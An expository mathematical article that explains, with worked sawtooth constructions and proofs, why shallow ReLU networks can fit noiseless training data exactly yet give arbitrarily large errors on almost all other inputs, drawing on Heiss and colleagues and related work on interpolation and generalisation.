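# Why shallow ReLU networks with zero training loss can generalise arbitrarily badly when neurons outnumber training points

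## What does the claim say?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights and biases. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A shallow network has a single layer of neurons between its input and output. These neurons often apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

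A shallow ReLU network can fit all its training examples exactly and still be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on almost every other input. Infinitely many such networks exist when there are at least as many neurons as training examples, even if every example is correct. This matters because people who train networks mostly watch the training loss fall, and zero training loss does not by itself guarantee accuracy on other inputs.

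### How neurons add up

Write N for the number of training examples, n for the number of neurons and d for the number of coordinates in an input. A shallow ReLU network is then a function of the form

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \max(0,\; v_k\cdot x + b_k).$$

Neuron k has input weights $v_k$ (one per input coordinate), a bias $b_k$ and an output weight $w_k$, and the network has one output bias $c$. The neuron is off, contributing nothing, where $v_k\cdot x + b_k$ is negative, and it contributes a linear term where $v_k\cdot x + b_k$ is positive. The border between these two regions is the neuron's kink. With one input coordinate the kink is the point $x = -b_k/v_k$, with two it is a line, and in general it is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

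The graph of the single neuron $2\max(0, x-1)$ is zero up to $x = 1$ and then climbs with slope 2. Every neuron in one dimension has this shape, possibly mirrored, flipped or stretched, and its slope changes by $w_k|v_k|$ as $x$ passes the kink from left to right.

Now take two:

$$p(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1).$$

To the left of 0 both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on, and the output is x. To the right of 1 both are on, and the output is $x-(x-1) = 1$, so the graph is a ramp with a flat section on either side. If the second output weight is −2 instead of −1, the output to the right of 1 becomes $2-x$ and the ramp turns into a peak. More neurons allow more kinks. In one dimension, the output of a network with n neurons is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph is an unbroken line of straight pieces, and there are at most n + 1 of them.

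### Loss on the examples, risk everywhere else

Suppose the training examples are the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both the ramp and the peak pass through both points. The usual way to express this is through the training loss, the average squared error on the examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of example i and $y_i$ is its label, the desired output. A network for which this average is zero fits every example exactly and is called a zero-loss network or, in much of the literature, an interpolating network. The ramp and the peak are both zero-loss networks, so their loss gives no basis for choosing between them, even though at $x = 3$ the ramp has the value 1 and the peak has the value −1.

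Which of them is closer to the truth depends on the true function $f^*$, which the training examples only sample. Data are noiseless when every label equals the true value, $y_i = f^*(x_i)$. The risk of a network is its expected loss on a new input drawn from the test distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the network will face in use. A network generalises well if its risk is low. In real applications the test distribution is unknown, so practitioners estimate the risk on a test set kept out of training.

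In the toy example the risk is easy to work out. Let the truth be $f^*(x) = x$, let test inputs fall evenly between 0 and 2, and consider all the networks

$$f_s(x) = \max(0,x) + s\max(0,x-1).$$

The second neuron outputs zero at both training points, so the training loss is zero for every value of $s$. The network is correct between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2 its error is $s(x-1)$, and averaging the squared error over the test inputs gives a risk of $s^2/6$. The ramp has $s=-1$ and risk 1/6, and the peak has $s=-2$ and risk 2/3. With $s = 100$ the risk is about 1,667.

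In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of why perfectly fitted models often predict well, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the difference between training error and true risk the generalisation gap. Classical statistical learning theory studies the conditions under which this gap is small, so that the training error is a reasonable estimate of the risk. A zero-loss network has no training error, so its gap equals its risk.

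The toy networks don't demonstrate the full claim, because they are correct everywhere between the two examples and go wrong only beyond the last one, where errors are less surprising. The claim is about networks that are wrong nearly everywhere, including between the examples.

### Where the claim comes from

Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019) state in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* that if the number of neurons n is at least the number of training points N, infinitely many loss-minimising shallow networks "generalize arbitrarily badly", even when the training data has no noise. The minimum loss here is zero, so "loss-minimising" and "zero-loss" mean the same thing. Their loss is the sum of the squared errors, not the average, but the two are zero in the same cases. A footnote defines "arbitrarily badly" by how much of the input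 space the network gets wrong.

The footnote does not include a proof. Heiss's doctoral thesis, *Inductive Bias of Neural Networks and Selected Applications* (2024), reprints the paper in revised form and adds the words "one can prove", but does not include a proof either.

The thesis tightens the wording by restricting the claim to ReLU. The 2019 definition of a shallow network admits any non-constant activation function with bounded steepness. That is too broad because it includes the function that returns its input unchanged. A network of such neurons is a single straight line however many neurons it has, so it cannot fit three points that do not lie on a line. The thesis also states that the claim holds for every training set, which is right as long as the same input does not appear twice with different labels. This never happens in noiseless data.

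In both texts the claim is the first half of what Heiss and colleagues call a "paradox of neural networks". People commonly describe the goal of training as minimising the training loss, yet a network that achieves this goal may be useless. The second half concerns gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It is not generally guaranteed to reach the minimum and in practice often stops well short of it, yet large trained networks tend to predict well. To resolve the paradox, Heiss and colleagues propose that gradient descent favours some functions over others, although the loss does not encode this preference. Most of the paper is a proof of this for a special kind of shallow network, and the claim about bad networks is used to show why such a preference is necessary. Heiss writes more bluntly in the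 thesis that the loss alone does "basically not tell us anything about the learned function".

### Why it matters that the data are noiseless

When a model fits its training data perfectly but predicts badly, the usual explanation is that it has fitted errors in the data. If some labels are wrong, a zero-loss network has to reproduce them, and it will probably be wrong on nearby inputs as well. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) calls it a classical tenet of statistical learning theory that exact interpolation of noisy data should lead to poor generalisation, though recent work has found settings where it does not.

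Noise also puts a floor under the risk. Suppose each label is the true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of any function f on a fresh noisy label is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f^*(X))^2\big] + \sigma^2,$$

so even the true function has risk $\sigma^2$. A network with zero training loss looks better than it can possibly be. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point for classification, where the label is a category: if the best possible classifier errs with probability q, the generalisation gap of a perfectly fitted one is at least q, no matter how much data there is.

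With noiseless data, neither irreducible error nor wrong labels can explain a network's high risk, because $f^*$ has zero risk and every label the network reproduces is correct. The bad network's errors arise because correct examples don't determine the function away from the training points. The noiseless version of the claim is therefore stronger, since it applies to training loss in general and not only to training on noisy labels.

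### The random-label experiment

The claim belongs to a debate that a single experiment did much to start. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, replaced all the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary networks on the result without changing the training settings. Inception, a deep image-recognition network, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons reached 99.3%. Both scored about 10% on test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, and with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, Inception again reached 100% in training but got 86% of the test images right, and the one-layer network got 51%. So an architecture that can memorise random labels still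 learns patterns that carry over to new images when the labels are true. The random-label results rule out the classical explanation for this, that the networks can only reach a limited range of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the explanations on offer in 2026 still don't fully account for the good performance on true labels.

The experiment shows that networks can memorise their training data, but it does not demonstrate the claim. The networks that failed on the test images had learned from labels that carried no information about the images, so no method could have done better. The one-layer network also had far fewer neurons than examples (512 against 50,000), although it had about 1.2 million adjustable weights and biases. The claim adds that a network with enough neurons can memorise its training data in a way that generalises badly even when all the labels are correct.

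### Existence, training and frequency

The claim is that some zero-loss networks generalise badly. It does not imply that training will produce one or that most zero-loss networks are bad. Those are separate questions, and the evidence on each is different.

The claim is that badly generalising zero-loss networks exist among all possible weight settings, so one construction is enough to prove it. Heiss and colleagues use "infinitely many" to mean infinitely many different functions, some of them as far apart as one likes. Infinitely many weight settings would be a weaker claim, because every network with a working neuron has infinitely many copies. Doubling the neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, and this can be repeated without limit. But there can be infinitely many good zero-loss networks too. In the toy family above, every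 s between −0.01 and 0.01 gives a nearly perfect network.

Whether training finds the bad networks depends on the procedure and its starting point. When a network has more parameters than its examples can determine, many settings minimise the loss, and *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that one must then ask which minimum an algorithm converges to, as well as whether it converges at all. A training procedure's preference for some zero-loss networks over others is called its implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that "optimization success alone does not guarantee statistical success". Heiss and colleagues give an example with 100 noisy points scattered around the constant function zero and a network of 100 neurons. After 10,000 passes through the data, training had produced a function that was smoother than the jagged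 zero-loss function and closer to the truth. Stopping short of a perfect fit was an advantage because the data were noisy, so the example is little evidence of what happens when the labels are exact.

How common the bad networks are depends on how they are counted. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, wrote without offering a proof that for large networks the vast majority of the minima "would horribly overfit". By contrast, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep Lifts*, draw weights at random from a bounded range, keep only draws that fit the data, and prove that the resulting network generalises if some smaller network could also explain the labels. However, their bound on the error grows with the ratio of neurons to examples, so it is informative only when the examples well outnumber the neurons, and the claim of Heiss and colleagues concerns the opposite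 case. For the models it studies, *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) finds that all but an exponentially small fraction of the zero-loss solutions perform about equally well. Such solutions could be called typical, but they could still generalise poorly.

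## How can a network fit every training point and be wrong almost everywhere else?

Let the true function be $f^*(x)=x$ on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the training set be the two points (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). For every real number t, the function

$$f_t(x) = x + t\,(0.5-|x|)$$

passes through both of them. The bracket is zero when $|x| = 0.5$, which happens at the two training inputs and nowhere else, so t has no effect on the training loss. At every other input the error is t times a non-zero number, and a large enough t makes it as large as one likes.

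Two ReLU neurons produce this function. On [−1, 1] it equals

$$f_t(x) = -\Big(1+\frac{t}{2}\Big) + (1+t)\max(0,\,x+1) - 2t\max(0,\,x).$$

The first neuron is on over the whole interval and supplies a straight line of slope 1 + t. The second switches on at x = 0 and lowers the slope by 2t, to 1 − t. At the left training input only the first neuron is on, and the output is

$$-1-\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1+t}{2} = -\frac12.$$

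At the right training input both are on, and the output is

$$-1-\frac{t}{2}+\frac{3(1+t)}{2}-t = \frac12.$$

Both labels come out right, and t cancels each time.

Every network in the family $f_t$ has zero training loss. When $t = 0$, the second neuron has no effect and the network equals the true function. Halfway between the training points, where the true value is 0, the output is $f_t(0)=t/2$. If test inputs are uniformly distributed over the interval, the risk is $t^2/12$.

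When t = 2,000,000, the graph climbs with slope 2,000,001 to a height of one million at x = 0, then falls with slope −1,999,999. It passes through the band between −9999 and 9999 only twice, once near each training point, and each crossing is about 0.01 wide. Together the crossings cover a length of 0.019998 in an interval of length 2, or 0.9999% of it. On the other 99.0001%, the output exceeds 9999 in absolute value, while the true value never exceeds 1. Heiss and colleagues use the same figures, 9999 and 99%, to spell out their claim for any number of training points and input coordinates. Extending the two-point example to that general claim takes two more steps.

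### One steep line through each point

The two-point network passes through each training point on a very steep line and changes direction between them. The same construction works for any N points with different inputs.

Sort the points so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_N$, all in [−1, 1], and call their labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Choose a large number M. Through the first point draw a line of slope +M, through the second a line of slope −M, through the third +M again, and so on. With $s_i = +1$ for odd i and $s_i = -1$ for even i, line number i is

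$$\ell_i(x) = y_i + s_i M (x - x_i).$$

The network follows the first line until it meets the second, then the second until it meets the third, and so on to the last point, forming a sawtooth.

The slopes alternate to save neurons. If every line had slope +M, the graph would have to come back down between each point and the next, which takes two kinks per gap. Lines of opposite slope meet without a connecting segment, so one kink per gap is enough.

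It remains to check that they meet in the right place. Setting $\ell_i(x) = \ell_{i+1}(x)$ and solving for x gives the crossing point

$$z_i = \frac{x_i + x_{i+1}}{2} + s_i\,\frac{y_{i+1}-y_i}{2M}.$$

This is the midpoint of the gap plus a correction that shrinks as M grows. The crossing lies strictly between the two training inputs exactly when the correction is smaller than half the gap, that is, when

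$$M > \frac{|y_{i+1}-y_i|}{x_{i+1}-x_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the steepness of the data between the two points. There are N − 1 gaps, so some finite M exceeds the steepness in all of them. The crossings then fall in the order $x_1 < z_1 < x_2 < z_2 < \dots < x_N$. Each training point therefore lies on the part of the graph that follows its own line, so the training loss is exactly zero.

At the crossing $z_i$ the network's output is

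$$\frac{y_i+y_{i+1}}{2} + s_i M\,\frac{x_{i+1}-x_i}{2},$$

the average of the two labels plus or minus M times half the gap. The first gap holds a peak, the second a trough, and their sizes grow in proportion to M.

The two-point example is also a sawtooth network when t is above 1, though its slopes, 1 + t and 1 − t, differ in size. Slopes of equal size keep the formulas short, but the argument also works when the lines differ in steepness, provided each is steeper than the data in the gaps beside it.

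### Counting the neurons

The sawtooth has N straight pieces and N − 1 kinks. One neuron with its kink at −1 supplies the first line, and each crossing needs one more neuron to reverse the slope:

$$f(x) = c + M\max(0,\,x+1) - 2M\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} s_i \max(0,\,x - z_i), \qquad c = y_1 - M(x_1+1).$$

That makes 1 + (N − 1) = N neurons. Setting the output weights of any extra neurons to zero extends the construction to every n ≥ N.

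N is also close to the minimum number of neurons for a graph of this shape. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a function of one variable with p straight pieces never needs more than p neurons in a single hidden layer and always needs at least p − 1. When the slopes are exactly M and −M, all N neurons are necessary. With only N − 1, each neuron would have to sit at one of the kinks and change the slope there by 2M or −2M. The slope of the first piece could then come only from neurons that are active to the left of their kinks. Each of those contributes 2M or −2M, and no sum of such terms equals M or −M.

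The formula above is flat to the left of −1, where its first neuron is off. We can make the sawtooth steep over the whole line by replacing the first two neurons with a pair that share the kink $z_1$ and are active on opposite sides of it, each with output weight −M, and setting c to the height of the first peak. The network still has N neurons, and the function doesn't change on the interval.

Zhang and colleagues came close to this construction in the paper that reported the random-label experiment, where they prove that a network with N ReLU neurons can take any N values on N distinct inputs. For one-dimensional inputs, they put one kink to the left of the first training input and one in each gap between neighbouring inputs. The network's output at the first input then depends only on the first neuron, its output at the second on the first two neurons, and so on. The output weights can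 therefore be chosen from left to right, each fitting one more point without changing the output at earlier ones. In matrix terms, the equations for the output weights are triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, so they always have exactly one solution.

The sawtooth's kinks lie in the gaps between training points, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' proof. Their proof needs only an exact fit, so it lets the kinks fall anywhere within the gaps and does not track the output between the training points. In the sawtooth, the kinks are fixed at the crossings $z_i$, and the output bias is chosen to make the first line steep. The exact fit then forces every later output weight to be 2M or −2M.

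### How much of the interval stays close to the labels

Choose a threshold K, say 9999, and ask where the output is at most K in size. On the stretch that follows line i, the output differs from the label $y_i$ by exactly $M|x-x_i|$. If the output is at most K in size, this difference is at most $K+|y_i|$, so

$$|x - x_i| \le \frac{K+|y_i|}{M}.$$

All such inputs lie in a window of width $2(K+|y_i|)/M$ around the training input. There are N windows, and if no label is larger than Y in size, their total width is at most $2N(K+Y)/M$. The interval has length 2, so the windows cover at most a fraction $N(K+Y)/M$ of it. Setting this to 1% gives

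$$M = 100\,N\,(K+Y).$$

With that slope or any larger one, the output exceeds K in absolute value on at least 99% of [−1, 1]. For N = 5, K = 9999 and Y = 1, the formula gives M = 5,000,000.

M must still be larger than the steepest slope between neighbouring training points. If all labels are between −1 and 1, neighbouring labels differ by at most 2, so a slope of five million is enough unless two inputs are within 0.0000004 of each other. In that case, a larger M fits the points and makes the windows even narrower.

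Suppose the true function is again $f^*(x) = x$ and the five training inputs are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With M = 5,000,000, the output bias is −1,000,000.8 and the five neurons are as follows.

| Neuron | Kink | Output weight | Slope to the right of the kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 2 | −0.59999996 | −10,000,000 | −5,000,000 |
| 3 | −0.20000004 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
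| 4 | 0.20000004 | −10,000,000 | −5,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.59999996 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

At the training input −0.8, only the first neuron is on, and the output is −1,000,000.8 + 5,000,000 × 0.2 = −0.8. At −0.4, the second neuron is on as well, and the output is −1,000,000.8 + 3,000,000 − 1,999,999.6 = −0.4. The network fits the other three training points in the same way. Between the points, the output swings to roughly plus or minus one million.

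The kinks sit 0.00000004 away from the midpoints of the gaps, and these shifts make the fit exact. If the kinks were at the midpoints, the second output would be −0.8 instead of −0.4.

Moving an input by 0.002 from a training point changes the output by 10,000. If an output counts as correct when it is within 0.1 of the truth, the neighbourhood of correct outputs around each training point is 0.00000004 wide. A test input drawn uniformly from the interval has about one chance in ten million of landing in one of the five neighbourhoods.

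### Inputs with several coordinates

When inputs have d coordinates there is no natural order in which to sort them. The remedy is to choose a direction, which is a vector u of length 1, and replace each training input $x_i$ by the single number $u\cdot x_i$, its position along that direction. If all N positions differ, the one-dimensional construction applies to them. The network is then

$$f(x) = c + M\max(0,\,u\cdot x+\sqrt d) - 2M\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} s_i\max(0,\,u\cdot x - z_i).$$

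Here the points are numbered by position, the $z_i$ are the crossings computed from the positions and labels, and $c = y_1 - M(u\cdot x_1 + \sqrt d)$. The network still has $N$ neurons, all with input weights $u$. The first kink has moved to $-\sqrt d$ because $u\cdot x$ never falls below that value on the cube $[-1,1]^d$, so the first neuron is active throughout the cube.

If the N inputs are distinct, there is always a direction u along which they have N different positions. Two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ have the same position only if u is perpendicular to $x_i - x_j$. For each pair of points, this excludes two opposite directions in the plane, one great circle on the sphere of directions in three dimensions, and in general a set with no area. There are N(N−1)/2 pairs, and finitely many sets with no area cannot cover the sphere, so a direction drawn at random works with probability 1. Hernández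 and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that such a direction exists as the first step towards fitting data with networks only two neurons wide but many layers deep. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same fact in a single sentence.

For example, take the four training inputs (±0.5, ±0.5), the corners of a square. Along either axis, the corners form two pairs that each share a position. Along a diagonal, two opposite corners share a position. Along the direction $u = (1,2)/\sqrt5$, all four have different positions, at about −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67. The network's graph is then like a sheet of corrugated iron, with straight ridges and valleys perpendicular to $u$.

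Because the output depends only on $u\cdot x$, it does not change when x moves perpendicular to u. The windows around the training points therefore become flat slabs. Inputs where the output is at most K in size all lie in the N slabs

$$\Big\{x : |u\cdot x - u\cdot x_i| \le \frac{K+|y_i|}{M}\Big\}.$$

In the square example these are four thin stripes, each running through one of the training inputs.

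A slab's share of the cube depends on its thickness and on how large a flat slice through the cube can be. *Extremal sections and projections of certain convex bodies* (2022), a survey, gives the sharp answer, which is due to Ball: for a cube with sides of length 1, no slice through the centre has a (d−1)-dimensional volume above $\sqrt2$, whatever the dimension. In a square the longest slice is the diagonal, which has exactly that length. Slices that miss the centre are no larger than the parallel slice through it. Scaled up to $[-1,1]^d$, whose sides have length 2, the bound becomes $\sqrt2\cdot 2^{d-1}$. A slab of thickness $2(K+Y)/M$ therefore fills at most this fraction of the cube:

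$$\frac{2(K+Y)}{M}\cdot\frac{\sqrt2\cdot 2^{d-1}}{2^d} = \frac{\sqrt2\,(K+Y)}{M}.$$

The N slabs together fill at most N times as much. A slope of $100\sqrt2\,N(K+Y)$ keeps their total below 1% of the cube. For N = 5, K = 9999 and Y = 1, that slope is about 7.07 million. It does not depend on the dimension d, so it is enough for inputs with any number of coordinates. This proves the statement of Heiss and colleagues on $[-1,1]^d$.

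As in one dimension, M must also exceed the steepness of the data, now measured along u. This can be the stricter condition, because inputs that are far apart in the cube can lie at almost the same position along u. If their labels differ, the line between them is steep even when the true function changes slowly. A poor choice of direction can therefore raise the M needed for an exact fit, but the required M is still finite for any finite training set.

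### Where the proof uses distinct inputs

The proof uses the assumption that the training inputs are distinct in two places. In one dimension, the condition on M involves dividing by the gap between neighbouring inputs, so that gap must not be zero. In several dimensions, the proof needs a direction that separates the inputs, and no direction separates two copies of the same input. In noiseless data, repeated inputs always have the same label, so one can delete the duplicates and fit the remaining points.

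The proof places no other conditions on the labels. The construction is the same whether they come from a straight line, a complicated function or a random number generator. It therefore covers noiseless labels too, and making the labels more accurate does not remove the sawtooth networks.

The true function may depend on directions unrelated to u. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study bad zero-loss networks that arise from such a mismatch. Their inputs are Gaussian, there are as many training points as coordinates, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. They observe that with at least as many neurons as training points, there are always zero-loss networks whose input weights align poorly with those directions, and that this makes their risk large. These networks are bad in a milder sense than sawtooth networks, whose error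 has no upper limit. Their risk exceeds the best achievable risk by at least a fixed multiple of the average squared label, which is an error of the same order as always predicting zero.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for classification into two classes, using squared error or any other loss that reaches its minimum. For some noiseless data distribution and any number of training points, every sufficiently wide shallow ReLU network has weights that minimise the training loss yet classify at most half of new inputs correctly. These weights all lie between −1 and 1, so large individual weights are not the cause. However, the required width may be much larger than N, and the theorem relies on a specially chosen distribution, whereas the sawtooth construction applies to every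 training set with distinct inputs.

### Why there are infinitely many

Every value of M above the threshold needed for the fit and the 99% bound gives a bad zero-loss network. These networks all compute different functions, because M is the slope at the first training point. Making the first line fall instead of rise gives a second bad network for each M.

*Interpolation property of shallow neural networks* uses a similar choice of direction to prove that N neurons can fit N distinct points for a much wider class of activation functions. It also shows that if any setting of the weights gives zero loss, infinitely many do. Different weights can compute the same function, but the sawtooth networks compute different functions, whose outputs can differ by arbitrarily large amounts between the training points. In one dimension, increasing the slope from M to M′ raises the first peak by $(M'-M)(x_2-x_1)/2$.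 In the five-point example, increasing the slope from five million to ten million raises that peak from about one million to about two million without changing the outputs at the five training inputs.

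## What does "arbitrarily badly" mean?

Fix N training points with distinct inputs in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and fix a number of neurons n ≥ N. The claim that zero-loss networks can generalise arbitrarily badly then means that for every bound K and every share e above 0, there is a zero-loss network f with n neurons for which

$$\lambda\big(\{x\in[-1,1]^d : |f(x)|\le K\}\big) < e\cdot 2^d.$$

Here λ is Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to sets of almost any shape, and $2^d$ is the volume of the cube. The output therefore exceeds K in absolute value on all but a share e of the cube. Heiss and colleagues give the case K = 9999 and e = 1% in their footnote. For any other K and e, a sawtooth network with a slope above $\sqrt2\,N(K+Y)/e$ is enough, where Y again bounds the size of the labels.

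The case in the footnote holds for every training set, so it already implies part of the general statement. If we divide all the labels by 1,000, some network fits these smaller labels and exceeds 9999 on 99% of the cube. Multiplying its output weights and output bias by 1,000 gives a network that fits the original labels and exceeds 9,999,000 on the same 99%. Scaling by larger factors makes K as large as we like but leaves the share at 99%, so smaller values of e still require steeper sawtooth networks.

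The definition concerns the size of the network's output, whereas the error is the distance between that output and the true function $f^*$. If $|f^*|$ is at most B on the cube, the error is more than K − B wherever the output exceeds K, so setting K = R + B makes the error at least R there. Such a B exists whenever $f^*$ is continuous.

Both K and e are necessary. In the two-point example, the network with t = 0.001 differs from the true function at every input except −0.5 and 0.5, but never by more than 0.0005. Mathematicians would still call it wrong "almost everywhere", which means everywhere outside a set of measure zero.

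### The network comes after K and e

The definition lets the network depend on K and e. If the network had to be chosen first, its output would have to exceed every K on almost the whole cube. This is impossible because a ReLU network is continuous, so its output has a largest absolute value on the cube and cannot exceed a K equal to that value.

For example, the five-neuron sawtooth with a slope of five million never exceeds 1,000,000.8 in absolute value on [−1, 1]. It is bad enough for K = 9999 but not for K = 2,000,000, which requires a different network with a slope of about one billion. Every zero-loss network has a finite error, but there is no largest error among them. The number of neurons does not have to grow with K or 1/e, because n is fixed before K and e are chosen.

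The share e cannot be zero either. A zero-loss network fits each training point exactly and is continuous around it, so if the true function is also continuous, the network is accurate in some small neighbourhood of every training point. These neighbourhoods always have positive volume, though in a sawtooth network they shrink as the slope grows.

Mücke and Steinwart (2019) use nearly the same phrase in another sense in *Global Minima of DNNs*. They remark that a method "can learn arbitrarily bad" when its risk approaches the best possible value arbitrarily slowly as the training set grows. Heiss and colleagues instead claim that the error can be arbitrarily large for a fixed training set.

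### Why one tall spike is not enough

A large maximum error is much easier to produce. Three neurons make a spike of height H and half-width w around a point a:

$$\frac{H}{w}\Big[\max(0,x-a+w)-2\max(0,x-a)+\max(0,x-a-w)\Big].$$

This function is zero outside the interval from a − w to a + w and equals H at a. If that interval contains no training points, adding the spike to a network that equals the true function keeps the training loss at zero. If H is one million and w is $10^{-18}$, the maximum error is a million. The network is still exactly right on all but a share $10^{-18}$ of [−1, 1], so a user would never notice the spike. For uniformly distributed test inputs, the network's risk is about 0.0000003.

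Whether a narrow spike matters on average depends on how one measures the error. For uniform test inputs, the mean of the error raised to the power p is

$$\frac{H^p\,w}{p+1}.$$

If the spike grows taller and thinner with $w = 1/H^2$, the mean absolute error (p = 1) is 1/(2H), which tends to zero. The mean squared error stays at 1/3, and the mean cubed error is H/4, which tends to infinity.

Spikes of this kind also appear without anyone planting them. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies networks with one input coordinate that fit noisy labels exactly and have the smallest possible sum of squared weights. When two training inputs lie extremely close together and have different labels, the network forms a tall spike there. For p below 2, the mean of the pth power of the error stays, with high probability, within a constant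 factor of the true function's error on noisy labels as the training set grows, and this constant grows like 1/(2 − p). For p = 2 and above, the mean tends to infinity. If the training inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, the mean stays bounded for every p, because no two inputs are unusually close.

So these networks have unbounded squared risk, but they are not arbitrarily bad in the sense of Heiss and colleagues, which requires terrible predictions on nearly all inputs. If the mean absolute error is at most C, the error can exceed K on at most a fraction C/K of test inputs, since otherwise those inputs alone would push the mean above C. The error is therefore at most 100C on at least 99% of inputs. Terrible predictions on the few remaining inputs can still make the squared risk infinite.

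A function can also be steep at the training points and still generalise well. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) constructs "signal plus spike" functions, in which a smooth part follows the true function and a narrow spike at each training input reaches the noisy label. As the training set grows, the squared risk of such a function approaches the best possible value even though it fits all the noise. Haas and colleagues prove this for kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training inputs, and carry the idea over to wide networks by adding small, rapid fluctuations to the ReLU function. They also prove that, for common kernels and a fixed number of input coordinates, a function that fits the noise without such steep spikes cannot reach the best possible risk. Signal-plus-spike functions are wrong only in narrow windows around the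 training inputs, whereas a sawtooth network is wrong everywhere outside such windows.

### Distances between zero-loss networks

The usual measure of a function's overall size on the cube is its $L^p$ norm,

$$\|f\|_p=\Big(\int_{[-1,1]^d}|f(x)|^p\,dx\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

The definition puts a floor under this norm. The region where |f| exceeds K has a volume of more than $(1-e)2^d$, and on it the integrand is larger than $K^p$. The rest of the cube cannot contribute a negative amount. It follows that

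$$\|f\|_p \ge K\,\big((1-e)\,2^d\big)^{1/p}.$$

Forrest's *Modes of Convergence* uses the same step to prove that functions which converge in an $L^p$ norm also converge in measure, meaning that the volume of the region where they differ from their limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. For K = 9999, e = 1%, one input coordinate and p = 2, the floor is about 14,070. The factor $2^{d/p}$ only reflects the size of the cube, so with an average in place of the integral, the floor for p = 2 is about 9,949 in every dimension.

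Now take any zero-loss network g. Its norm is finite because it is continuous. Choose a second zero-loss network f whose norm is larger than that of g by at least R. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|f-g\|_p \ge \|f\|_p-\|g\|_p \ge R.$$

R can be any number, so zero-loss networks can be arbitrarily far apart in every $L^p$ norm, as Heiss and colleagues conclude in their footnote. In the two-point example, the networks $f_s$ and $f_t$ agree at both training points but are exactly $|s-t|/\sqrt6$ apart in the $L^2$ norm.

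### From volume to risk

Volume gives every part of the cube the same weight, whereas a test distribution may favour some parts over others. Suppose the test distribution has a density, so that the probability of a region is the integral of the density over it. If the density is never larger than c, a region of volume less than $e\,2^d$ has a probability of less than $c\,e\,2^d$, which tends to zero with e. Unbounded densities behave in the same way, though they may require a much smaller e. So for every K and every δ above 0, some zero-loss network has an output of at most K in size with probability less than δ. If $|f^*|$ never exceeds B and K is larger than B, the risk of this network satisfies

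$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f^*(X))^2\big]\ge(1-\delta)(K-B)^2.$$

With δ fixed at 1/2, the right-hand side tends to infinity as K grows, so the squared risk of zero-loss networks has no upper bound.

The risk of $t^2/12$ in the two-point example follows from the error $t(0.5-|x|)$, because |X| is uniform on [0, 1] when X is uniform on [−1, 1]:

$$t^2\int_0^1(0.5-r)^2\,dr=\frac{t^2}{12}.$$

For $t = 2{,}000{,}000$ the risk, $t^2/12$, is about 333 billion, and its square root, a typical size for the error, is about 577,000. Choosing $t=\sqrt{12R}$ gives a risk of $R$.

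The slope required depends on the test distribution as well as on K and e. Suppose 99% of test inputs are spread evenly within 0.001 of the five training inputs in the earlier example, and the other 1% are uniform on [−1, 1]. The network with a slope of five million still exceeds 9999 on 99% of the interval, but on fewer than 1% of test inputs, because its output only reaches about 5,000 within 0.001 of a training input. With a slope of one billion, the output again exceeds 9999 on 99% of test inputs.

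### Probability on hyperplanes and on training inputs

The argument also works without a density, provided each hyperplane $u\cdot x=u\cdot x_i$ has probability zero. These hyperplanes are points when d = 1, lines when d = 2 and planes when d = 3. As the slope M grows, the slabs around the training points shrink to these hyperplanes, so the probability of the slabs shrinks to zero and the risk grows without limit as before. Some work on shallow ReLU networks assumes this condition. For example, *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (2023) calls a distribution "nice" only if every hyperplane has probability zero and a further condition holds.

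Mücke and Steinwart make a weaker assumption, that a cube of half-width t around any point has probability at most a constant times t. Every bounded density satisfies this, and so does a uniform distribution of test inputs along a line segment in the plane, even though the line then has probability 1. This is enough because their networks, which have two hidden layers, fit the labels inside small cubes around the training inputs rather than in slabs.

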